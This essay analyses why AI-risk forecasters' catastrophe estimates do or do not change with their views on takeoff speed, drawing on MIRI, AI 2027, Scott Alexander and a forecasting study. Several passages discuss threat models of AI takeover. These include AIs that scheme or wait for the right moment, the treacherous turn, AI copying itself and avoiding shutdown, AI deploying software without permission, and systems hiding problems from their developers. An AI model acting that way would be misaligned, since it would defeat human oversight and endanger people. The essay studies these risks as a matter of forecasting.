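Christiano became more worried about the next few years as he came to expect AI to speed up its own development. Soares had already put the risk much higher in 2021, at about 77%. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Collier reports in *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review for the magazine *Asterisk*, that Yudkowsky doesn't believe his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. If they don't, news about takeoff speed should barely change his estimate.

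### Whether MIRI's conclusion needs a fast takeoff

MIRI thinks a fast takeoff is likely. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction for newcomers, argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. It gives four reasons. Within a year, computers went from losing every match against even the weakest Go professionals to winning every match against the strongest. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, while the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. An AI that could redesign itself might start an intelligence explosion.

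Language models have crossed the human range more slowly than Go programs did. Collier points out that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky was also sceptical of neural networks for years and has since admitted that this was a mistake.

Collier complains that none of this changed Yudkowsky's conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that AI systems will have alien goals because developers train them and can't write their values in by hand. But Yudkowsky already expected alien goals in 2006, when he assumed that developers would write AI by hand. Both arguments could be right, and a conclusion that survives a change of technology may be robust. Still, someone who would have expected alien goals either way can't treat the discovery that developers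 train AI systems as much additional evidence for them.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He and Yudkowsky both consider an intelligence explosion at least somewhat likely, but he thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if AI improves fairly slowly. Collier had written that fast takeoff plays a major role in the book's fictional takeover. Harms disagreed, because Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote about AIs that can't improve themselves much until well after humanity has lost control. They also said they could have told a similar story about thousands of AIs waiting for the right moment to act together. In the book's online supplement, which Harms quotes, they say it is hard to predict whether a single AI would come to dominate.

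Collier objects mainly to the book's claim that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. She thinks this holds only if the superintelligence is so different from earlier systems that nobody can learn much from them. Harms compares the situation to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have only just detected. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, all of it relevant, but if the mission fails, everyone dies. He thinks research on weaker systems is useful but insufficient, because AIs that clearly can't take over may have no reason to think about doing so, and the first AI that can may be the first to scheme seriously.

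In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier accepted that she had overstated the book's dependence on an intelligence explosion. She still thought its scenario needed a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. This narrower claim is harder to dismiss. Even if humanity gets only one attempt whatever the takeoff speed, as Harms argues, whether that attempt is likely to fail depends on how much AI developers have learned by then.

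Takeoff speed matters somewhat in MIRI's own explanation. *The Problem* lists three disadvantages for developers: they must succeed on the first critical try, they will have little time to iterate, and they will have no experience of solving the problem on weaker systems. Only the first holds at every takeoff speed. A ten-year takeoff would give developers time to iterate and might give them relevant experience. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

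Harms agrees that going slowly is broadly helpful, so he presumably thinks p(D|F) is higher than p(D|G). If catastrophe is more likely than not even in a gradual takeoff, the two differ by less than 50 percentage points. But someone could accept everything Harms says about the book and still think that a gradual takeoff would nearly halve the risk.

Some readers doubt that any argument for human extinction from AI works without an intelligence explosion. In *Why are we worried about ASI*, a comment on MIRI's introduction, one of them complained that people who set the explosion aside usually list smaller problems, which society could handle as it handles problems with other technologies. The reply was that MIRI's introduction includes the possibility of an explosion. That's true, but it doesn't show how strong the case would be without one.

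### The title and the probability

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim, while an overall probability of catastrophe also depends on the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Harms makes this distinction in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to another reviewer. Yudkowsky and Soares call it an easy call that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but they don't say the same about whether anyone will do so soon. Someone who is 95% sure of the conditional claim and thinks there is a 40% chance that a lasting international ban prevents superintelligence would put the overall risk at 57%.

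Harms dislikes combining the two, because people might take comfort in the possibility of a ban without working towards one. He also separates the book's claim from its authors' confidence in it. Their pessimism comes from years of trying and failing to find solutions, and he thinks a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic after reading one short book is making a mistake.

MIRI published its research leadership's estimate that the chance of human extinction is "upward of 90%" if governments don't adopt an aggressive policy response in the near term. This is a group estimate, so it doesn't show whether Yudkowsky's differs from Soares's. In 2021 Soares gave about a 90% chance of existential catastrophe if people became able to build dangerous AI by 2070. The newer figure covers only extinction, assumes no aggressive government response and gives only a lower bound, so his estimate could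 have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

An estimate this high can't depend much on takeoff speed unless the person is very sure that takeoff will be fast. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 60% chance, and believes extinction would then be certain, must still put the risk without one at 75% or more to reach 90% overall. This supports Yudkowsky's statement that his conclusion doesn't need a fast takeoff, but it only shows what he must believe about gradual takeoffs, and Collier asks whether he has good reason to believe it.

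In his *Book Review* (2025), posted on Astral Codex Ten shortly before the book's release, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that MIRI thinks the public has tired of cautious messages and might act if someone made the case without ambivalence. He accepts that MIRI is sincere. But a title chosen for its effect on the public is an even less reliable guide than most titles to its authors' exact probabilities.

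A much lower estimate might justify some of the same policies. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book argued that nobody should be more than 90% confident that a race to superintelligence would go well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book didn't argue for a 10% chance and that he wasn't disputing one. He said someone could consistently hold that estimate and believe that only a global moratorium would help, but he didn't know anyone who did.

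The reviewer Harms was answering, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, put the risk of extinction or complete loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, he thought there was a 70% chance that ordinary training would make them safe. If that failed, there was a 70% chance that better methods would work. If those failed too, there was a 60% chance that people would catch dangerous AIs and shut them down, and after that a 20% chance that AI couldn't defeat humanity anyway:

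0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 2.6%

A sudden takeoff would most directly affect the hope of catching dangerous AIs in time. Without that hope, the total rises to 6.5%. If a sudden takeoff also halved the chance that better alignment methods would work, the total would be about 14%. Someone who kept the hope of catching dangerous AIs but was certain that both kinds of alignment work would fail would reach 29%. On these numbers, the disagreement with MIRI is mostly about how hard alignment is, and a change of view about takeoff alone would leave most of it unresolved.

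Harms thought the five steps made the risk look smaller than it was, which was also Soares's complaint about Carlsmith's six steps. Harms also gave an example where splitting up the question exaggerates the risk. If you give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, because 99% feels reasonable for any one year, you get a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

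### Hubinger's "above 10%"

Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment science. In September 2026 his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger publicly agreed, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade".

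Hubinger's deadline is 2036, and Coxon's is several years earlier, but Axios summarised the warnings from Anthropic's staff as being about "this decade". A reader who applied Hubinger's number to this decade would think him more worried about the next few years than his statement implies.

Hubinger gave two reasons. According to Gaydio, a British radio station, he considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising when AI builds a smarter version of itself, which he said "is happening faster than we thought". Fortune (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to produce one. The first reason suggests that he had become more concerned, but the posts quoted in the press include no earlier probability. It is also unclear from them whether "faster" meant that self-improving AI would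 arrive sooner or improve more quickly once it arrived. We therefore can't tell from Hubinger's number whether his estimate followed a change in his view of takeoff.

Hubinger's estimate is also hard to compare with other people's. In the same week, Christiano put the chance of irreversible loss of control within three years at 15%. Hubinger's estimate covers a period more than three times as long, which should make it higher, but it is for extinction, which should make it lower because AI could take control and leave people alive. He also gave no upper limit. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people treated his post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, but neither explanation bears on whether 10% is too high.

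### Kokotajlo and Lifland's changing dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland changed their published forecast dates more than once, and unlike Hubinger they gave specific years. With Thomas Larsen, they wrote most of *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in 2025. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make it more engaging. In the story, AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027, and superintelligence arrives about a year after coding is fully automated.

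The story has two endings. In one, China is only a few months behind, so a company and the government ignore signs that the AI is working against them. AI systems gain control of the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and aligns its AI. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview recorded in 2026, Filan recalled that the authors thought the first ending more likely, and Lifland did not dispute it.

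Lifland said the team had tried to write a good ending for a world in which a few months wasn't long enough to solve alignment. They struggled to make the politics realistic, because governments would have had to cooperate for much longer. Even in the good ending they published, people couldn't be confident that the AI was safe. The team clearly thought a lack of time was part of the danger, but whether there is enough time depends on how hard alignment is as well as how fast AI improves.

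Their median dates changed as follows.

| | When they began writing, 2024 | On publication, 2025 | By the 2026 interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AGI | About 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, automation of coding | Not given | 2030 | 2032 |

The second row understates the change, because Lifland's 2030 date was for a superhuman coder and his 2032 date was for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone. He said his forecasts had become one to three years later overall. The year each man considered most likely had changed less, and Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Lifland expected to move his dates slightly earlier, because Anthropic had since released Claude Opus 4.6 and reported rapid growth in revenue from its coding product.

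When Filan asked what their views were after the revisions, Lifland gave new dates for several kinds of AI but no new probability of catastrophe for himself or for Kokotajlo. So the interview doesn't show whether either man's risk estimate changed when his dates did.

When a researcher comes to expect AGI later, their estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe by a near deadline should fall, but an estimate with a distant deadline or none may hardly change. If they still think AGI is almost certain eventually, the second estimate falls only if they expect people to use the extra years to make AI safer.

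Lifland's earlier review of Carlsmith gives an idea of the effect when the deadline is distant. He put the risk by 2070 at about 30%, using Carlsmith's 65% chance that people would be able to build dangerous systems by then. In the 2026 interview he gave roughly a 75% chance of automated coders arriving by about 2040. Using 75% for the first premise and keeping the rest of his old numbers raises the total to 35%, and using 90% raises it to 42%. Neither figure is Lifland's estimate, because automated coders aren't the same as Carlsmith's power-seeking systems. Both are higher than 30%, even though he had just moved his dates back, because his dates were still earlier than the forecast he had borrowed from Carlsmith.

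Lifland forecast the length of takeoff separately from his dates. His median was two years between automated coders and superintelligence, twice as long as in *AI 2027*, and he gave a 20% chance that it would take more than about ten years. *AI 2027* was never exactly his median forecast, so the difference doesn't show that he had come to expect a slower takeoff since 2025.

His median for automated coders was 2032 and for AGI 2035, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. These medians can differ from the three-year gap between the dates because both forecasts have long tails. For example, suppose automated coders take 4, 6 or 9 years to arrive, with equal probability, and AGI follows 0, 1 or 7 years later, also with equal probability. The median for automated coders is 6 years and the median gap is 1 year, but the median of the nine possible totals is 9 years,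 so the two median dates are three years apart. Subtracting one published date from another could therefore suggest that a forecaster expects a much slower takeoff than they do.

Lifland thought slower takeoffs were plausible but less urgent, because people could address them later. This is a good reason to prepare for a fast takeoff first, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord had given similar advice years earlier. His reasoning suggests that he sees more hope in a slow takeoff, but we can't infer from it how much lower the risk would be.

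### Alexander's 20%

Alexander gave both kinds of forecast in *My AI Opinions* (2026), which he published after somebody misinterpreted his beliefs, so that he could show people a list of them. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He then estimated how long later stages would take.

| Time after AGI until | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
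|---|---|---|---|
| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own laboratories and factories could produce a century of technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

His medians imply a gradual takeoff, although he gave a one-in-four chance that humans would pass the "point of no return" in the last row within three years. He called the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his model, because nobody knows what happens when there is far more AI talent than computing power. He mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project and preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He found Lifland's general outlook more persuasive, and he couldn't fully follow the argument that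 a shortage of computing power wouldn't slow things down.

He put the chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want to eliminate humanity at 20%, given how much effort companies were making on safety. If companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged, he would say 50%. If AI didn't eliminate humanity, he gave a further 30% chance that something else would permanently reduce humanity's potential, such as a regime with abhorrent values, a bioweapon or a nuclear war. By definition, humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI past that point, so we can treat his first event as elimination:

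0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

Alexander still gave his p(doom) as 20% in the same list, so the 44% does not show that he had become more than twice as worried. The other 24 percentage points come from outcomes that his p(doom) evidently leaves out. Christiano's 22% for takeover and 46% for all irreversible damage differ for much the same reason.

Alexander also explained why his 20% estimate hadn't changed, though he thought it perhaps should have. He had first given it before he considered an international pause in AI development realistic. By 2026 he thought there was a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed all the danger, his estimate should have fallen to 12%. He didn't lower it, partly because he expected a pause mainly to postpone the danger, and delay doesn't reduce an estimate that has no deadline.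 He also thought pauses were more likely in scenarios that were already safer, where warnings come earlier and people have more time.

Alexander guessed that his real estimate was a few points above 20% assuming no pause and a few points below 20% once he allowed for the chance of one, and he rounded both to 20%. If the exact numbers were 22% and 18%, the risk in worlds with a pause would be about 12%. He admitted that he might be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. Few forecasters say this about themselves, but it could easily be true of others who have repeated the same round number for years.

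Takeoff speed affected his reasoning. He hoped that AI capable of solving alignment would arrive before AI capable of crossing the point of no return, so that millions of copies of it could do the research. A short takeoff would give them less time. He thought that having a good alignment team with years to work, rather than a mediocre team rushed by its company, would lower p(doom) by 20 percentage points.

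Suppose the same difference applied between takeoffs in which humans pass the point of no return within three years and longer ones. He gave the short ones a 25% chance, so a total risk of 20% would mean a 35% risk in a short takeoff and 15% in a longer one. If he then doubled the chance of a short takeoff to 50%, his total would rise to 25%.

Alexander didn't report any such change. He said his timelines were the same as when he worked on *AI 2027*, since they had always been a little longer than those of the group's median member. His 20% estimate therefore stayed the same in the absence of a new view of takeoff that might have moved it. Because he rounds 18% and 22% to the same number, his published estimate might not have changed even if that view had shifted moderately.

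## Why an estimate may fail to follow a takeoff view

Yudkowsky still expects catastrophe even though AI developed differently from how he had imagined, and Alexander has kept his estimate at 20% while admitting that perhaps he shouldn't have. When someone's view of takeoff changes but their estimate of catastrophe doesn't, there are at least five possible explanations. Any of them can produce the same published number, so the evidence for each has to come from the rest of the person's record.

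### Five explanations

A researcher's estimate may stay the same because takeoff speed never mattered much to their argument. The best evidence would be two similar estimates, one conditional on a fast takeoff and one on a gradual takeoff, made before the researcher's view of takeoff changed. An older text that argues for the risk without relying on speed would also help, such as Carlsmith's 2021 report, in which he declined to assume a fast takeoff. A researcher's statement that speed never mattered is much less convincing if it comes only after their view changed, because someone who simply wanted to keep their conclusion would say the same.

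A researcher's view may also have changed in two ways that offset each other. In the same year, they might come to expect a slower takeoff, which is reassuring, and an earlier start to it, which is alarming. Their estimate of the risk by 2035 could then stay the same or rise, while their estimate with no deadline should fall, unless they also think an early start leaves too little time to prepare.

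Sometimes the later estimate answers a different question, for instance about any AI takeover rather than extinction. Asking the researcher the original question again, in its original wording, would show whether their estimate had changed.

An estimate may also be too imprecise to show a change, as Christiano's would be if the change were only a few points. Asking researchers whether they are more or less worried than before would help, because a person can be sure they are less worried than last year and still say 20% both times.

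Finally, the person may have started with the conclusion and found new reasons for it whenever the old ones failed. In that case, each new argument would appear only after problems had emerged with the previous one. Bostrom published his arguments about goals and deception in 2014, in the same book as his argument about speed, so someone who relies on them now isn't using a replacement invented later. Collier's complaint that Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting alien goals have changed fits this explanation better, though it doesn't prove it.

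### Forecasters who disagreed for eight weeks

Few individuals have published enough to test these explanations, but *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports conditional estimates and reasons for changes among concerned and sceptical forecasters. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. In April and May 2023, participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

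The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but none of the reasons Rosenberg and colleagues list was a new view of takeoff speed. Three of them cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no explanation. The sixth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. In the study, existential catastrophe meant only extinction or an almost total collapse lasting a million years, so a takeover that left most people alive did not count.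 That person may therefore have lowered their estimate without becoming less afraid of AI.

The participants also searched for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

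Another question, close to one about an intelligence explosion, was whether by 2030 an AI would, without being asked, write software that was better at writing AI software and deploy it without permission. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 30% if this happened and about 21% if it didn't. With those figures, someone who raised the probability of such an event from 10% to 50% should raise their overall estimate of catastrophe by less than four percentage points. Some of the difference presumably reflects alarm at an AI acting without permission, so the effect of speed alone could be smaller.

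These medians are a rough guide, because they combine different people's answers and the researchers inferred the second figure instead of asking for it. They suggest that a faster takeoff would have made only a modest difference to the estimates of many of the concerned participants. The sceptics' median roughly doubled, from 0.10% to 0.21%, but both figures are 0% to the nearest percentage point.

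Participants also disagreed about whether rapid change would raise the risk of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a year of more than 15% growth in world output by 2070. At that rate output doubles in about five years, which is close to what Christiano calls a slow takeoff. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four no difference. Among the concerned participants, six said lower and five said higher. One reasoned that if AI could produce this growth, people must have learned to control it. A sceptic thought that a world sharing the same AI technology might be more exposed to its failures. Two people who came to expect faster growth at the same time could therefore move their estimates in opposite directions and leave the group's average unchanged.

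The study did find a link between expected pace and concern about AI, but it came from comparing different people. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the sceptics tended to see change as gradual. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. The groups' estimates of serious harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Those estimates covered a broader set of outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being.

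Some sceptics seem to have thought that gradual change would mostly postpone the danger. If they came to expect a faster takeoff, they would expect more of the danger before 2100, and their estimate of catastrophe by that date would rise even if they thought fast takeoffs were no more dangerous than slow ones in the long run. An estimate with a deadline can therefore follow a takeoff view only because the expected timing of the danger has changed.

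Surveys that divide the risk among scenarios don't reliably show how a researcher's estimate depends on takeoff speed either. Clarke and colleagues asked researchers in 2020 which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely. The organisers later warned that the scenarios weren't cleanly separate and that people should treat the results only as "signposts". A scenario's share of the total risk also depends on how likely the scenario is, as well as how dangerous it would be. Suppose a researcher puts the total at 20% and says half of it comes from fast takeoffs. If they think a fast takeoff is 20% likely, the risk is 50% in a fast takeoff and 12.5% in a gradual one. If they think it is 80% likely, these figures are reversed. Two researchers could therefore give the same survey answer while disagreeing about which kind of takeoff is more dangerous.

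### Whether anything could lower the estimate

The most serious charge against people whose estimates never fall is that no evidence could lower them. In 2014 the best-known case for alarm involved a sudden takeoff. Over the next decade, AI improved through systems that millions of people used and studied, yet many researchers stayed just as alarmed. When AI research sped up in 2026, they took it as bad news. Carlsmith's reasoning in 2023 implies that anyone who raises their estimate when progress is fast has to lower it when progress is slow.

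Other evidence can also leave an estimate unchanged, because opposite observations can both be read as signs of danger. A researcher can treat an AI's misbehavior as a warning and its good behavior as a possible sign that it is waiting until it can win. They can call companies reckless for ignoring a failure, or say that companies that fix one may only have taught the system to hide the problem. Nobody could check the prediction afterward, because the predicted catastrophe would leave no survivors. Each of these answers is reasonable by itself. But someone who has one for every possible observation isn't getting their confidence from observations, so the belief is no more trustworthy for having survived many of them.

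Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, raises a related doubt in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He thinks many of the early arguments about AI risk concerned imagined systems that have little in common with deep learning, the method behind present AI. He isn't sure which of the old worries, such as alien values, self-improvement and the treacherous turn, still apply, though some probably do. He accepts that an arbitrarily capable AI would be very dangerous, but doubts that we can infer much about the near future from this, because the dangers may show up earlier in limited and less harmful forms.

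An argument for expecting AI catastrophe can be sound without depending on takeoff speed. If nobody knows how to give a powerful AI goals that people would approve of, building one slowly won't fix that unless somebody discovers how along the way. People often accept a conclusion because of its most vivid argument and later realise that they didn't need it. Dropping an unnecessary assumption leaves an argument with fewer ways to be wrong. A person who isn't moved by evidence about takeoff speed may still be moved by other evidence. If their estimate depends on whether alignment research succeeds, progress in alignment should lower it, but they needn't respond equally to everything else.

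The 2023 study supports this reply, because its concerned group said in advance what would reassure them. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the group's median estimate was about 24% if there was no solution to alignment by 2030, but 2% if there was a theoretical solution that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. The group also said they would be less worried if years of testing had found no AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

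The answers don't fully refute the charge. The median concerned participant gave such a solution only a 5% chance, and experts chosen by the concerned group would have judged whether anyone had found one. Someone who says speed is irrelevant must also answer the best argument that it matters. One concerned participant, asked for the sceptics' strongest points, wrote that most extinction scenarios require an AI much smarter than every other agent, including other AIs. Aschenbrenner had made much the same point in 2021.

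Whether the charge is fair therefore depends on the person. It fails against anyone who said in advance what observation would reassure them and who would lower their estimate if they saw it. It is harder to answer for someone who once gave speed as a main reason for alarm, later stopped expecting a fast takeoff, and never said how much of the risk they had attributed to speed.

### Whether the numbers are worth following

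Even an honest and open-minded forecaster may have nothing solid to base a number on. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of AI existential risk. They say a probability needs support from either past cases or a reliable theory. Astronomers have both for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and they can estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

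Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases, and there is no theory from which to calculate its probability. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the number of people AI has killed so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for present systems, not the future ones people fear. That leaves only judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

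They also argue that a good track record can't show whom to trust. If one forecaster knew the true probability of every event, and another knew it too but never gave a number below 1%, telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. This is a strong objection to trusting someone who says 1% over someone who says one in a million.

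The objection is weaker for high estimates like Christiano's and Soares's. By the same scaling, detecting a forecaster who never went below 20% would take between several hundred and about 16,000 forecasts, depending on the rule. The bigger problem for these estimates is that skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to questions about the end of the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer forecasting specialists to AI experts if they had to rely on anyone, but one later result favours the experts. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted that AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. AI reached a gold-medal score in 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five years before the experts'.

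Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters mostly keep the beliefs they had when they entered the field, because there is so little evidence that could change them. If so, an unchanged estimate isn't evidence about the role of takeoff speed, since it would have stayed the same whatever the person learned.

Critics have answered the policy argument in several ways. In a comment on the essay at its earlier site, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make the risk worse. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, defends probabilities because they let people see who has been accurate about AI progress and can be used alongside scenario planning. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how people discuss extreme risks in public,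 argues that the bar for taking such a risk seriously should be low. A government could accept this and prepare for an AI catastrophe without believing any exact estimate.

These replies don't make the estimates precise. But comparing one person's estimates over time requires less accuracy than setting policy does, because a constant bias affects both the earlier and later estimates. If someone always gives three times the true risk, their estimate will still halve when the risk they perceive halves. The comparison fails if the bias changes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. If so, social pressure could keep a person's estimate high when a less alarming view of takeoff ought to lower it.

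### A small group that reads its own work

Sempere also worries about which arguments people hear. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has spent as long looking for counterarguments. Those who find the idea absurd usually work on something else. Believers can answer each newcomer's objection separately, so nobody has to weigh all the objections together.

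This selection could replace the reasons for a conclusion without anyone being dishonest. Once the case for a fast takeoff had weakened, people working on AI safety had a strong motive to ask how a gradual takeoff might go wrong, and few people had as strong a motive to spend years asking how it might go right. A reader who then kept their old estimate could have been weighing the available arguments fairly, even though those arguments were a biased sample.

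Arguments for true beliefs go through the same kind of selection. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters, who had compared the problem to Christian apologetics, noted that supporters of evolution had also built up a large stock of prepared answers to their opponents. Selection is a reason to discount an argument, but the argument still needs an answer. Sempere didn't discount the arguments entirely, and his own estimate of doom was around 10%. He also admitted that he might have made himself impossible to persuade with other people's arguments about AI, which is close to the complaint critics make about the other side. The 2023 study partly corrected the imbalance by paying sceptics to work on their case. After eight weeks, they still disagreed with the concerned group about as much as before.

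The researchers with long public records are also far from independent of one another. Soares, Aschenbrenner and Lifland all reviewed Carlsmith's report, Lifland borrowed one of Carlsmith's probabilities, and Alexander mostly defers to Lifland's group on timelines. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy as writing that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about these risks than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. Even the best group study, by the Forecasting Research Institute, had ties to the same circle. Open Philanthropy later funded that study, Open Philanthropy staff recommended concerned participants, and the sceptics' reading included a series of essays by Karnofsky.

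Ten people who influence one another provide much less evidence than ten strangers. If the errors in ten equally reliable estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as reliable as the average of two independent estimates. Participants in the study expected to be influenced by their peers. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. They thought the most likely reason was that people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information, though it could also be a wish to conform. If several people who influence one another raise their estimates in the same year, they may all be responding to one person's argument.

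Researchers also choose when to publish. If someone's estimate drifts between 10% and 20%, and they write about it only when something alarms them, their published numbers will mostly be near 20%. Someone who gradually stops worrying may move to another subject and never publish the lower number. Surveys have a similar weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* suggests that in earlier surveys of AI experts, the least speculative people might have thought the whole issue was stupid and not replied.

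### What a better record would hold

Most of this uncertainty comes from what people didn't write down. A forecaster could define a fast takeoff and state its probability, then give the probability of catastrophe in a fast takeoff and in a gradual one. They could answer identically worded questions on a fixed date each year, whether or not anything had alarmed them, and give the range of their answers over several weeks. If they changed the wording, they could answer both the old and new versions once.

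*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes asking separately how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would distinguish someone who says 20% after weighing a lot of evidence from someone who says 20% because there is hardly any.

The forecaster should also record the reason for each change when they make it, including changes that cancel out. If they come to think a fast takeoff is less likely but publish the same overall estimate, they should note what else made AI look more dangerous, such as a serious failure that companies had ignored. If they recorded no reason, they may have rounded the number or kept it out of habit.
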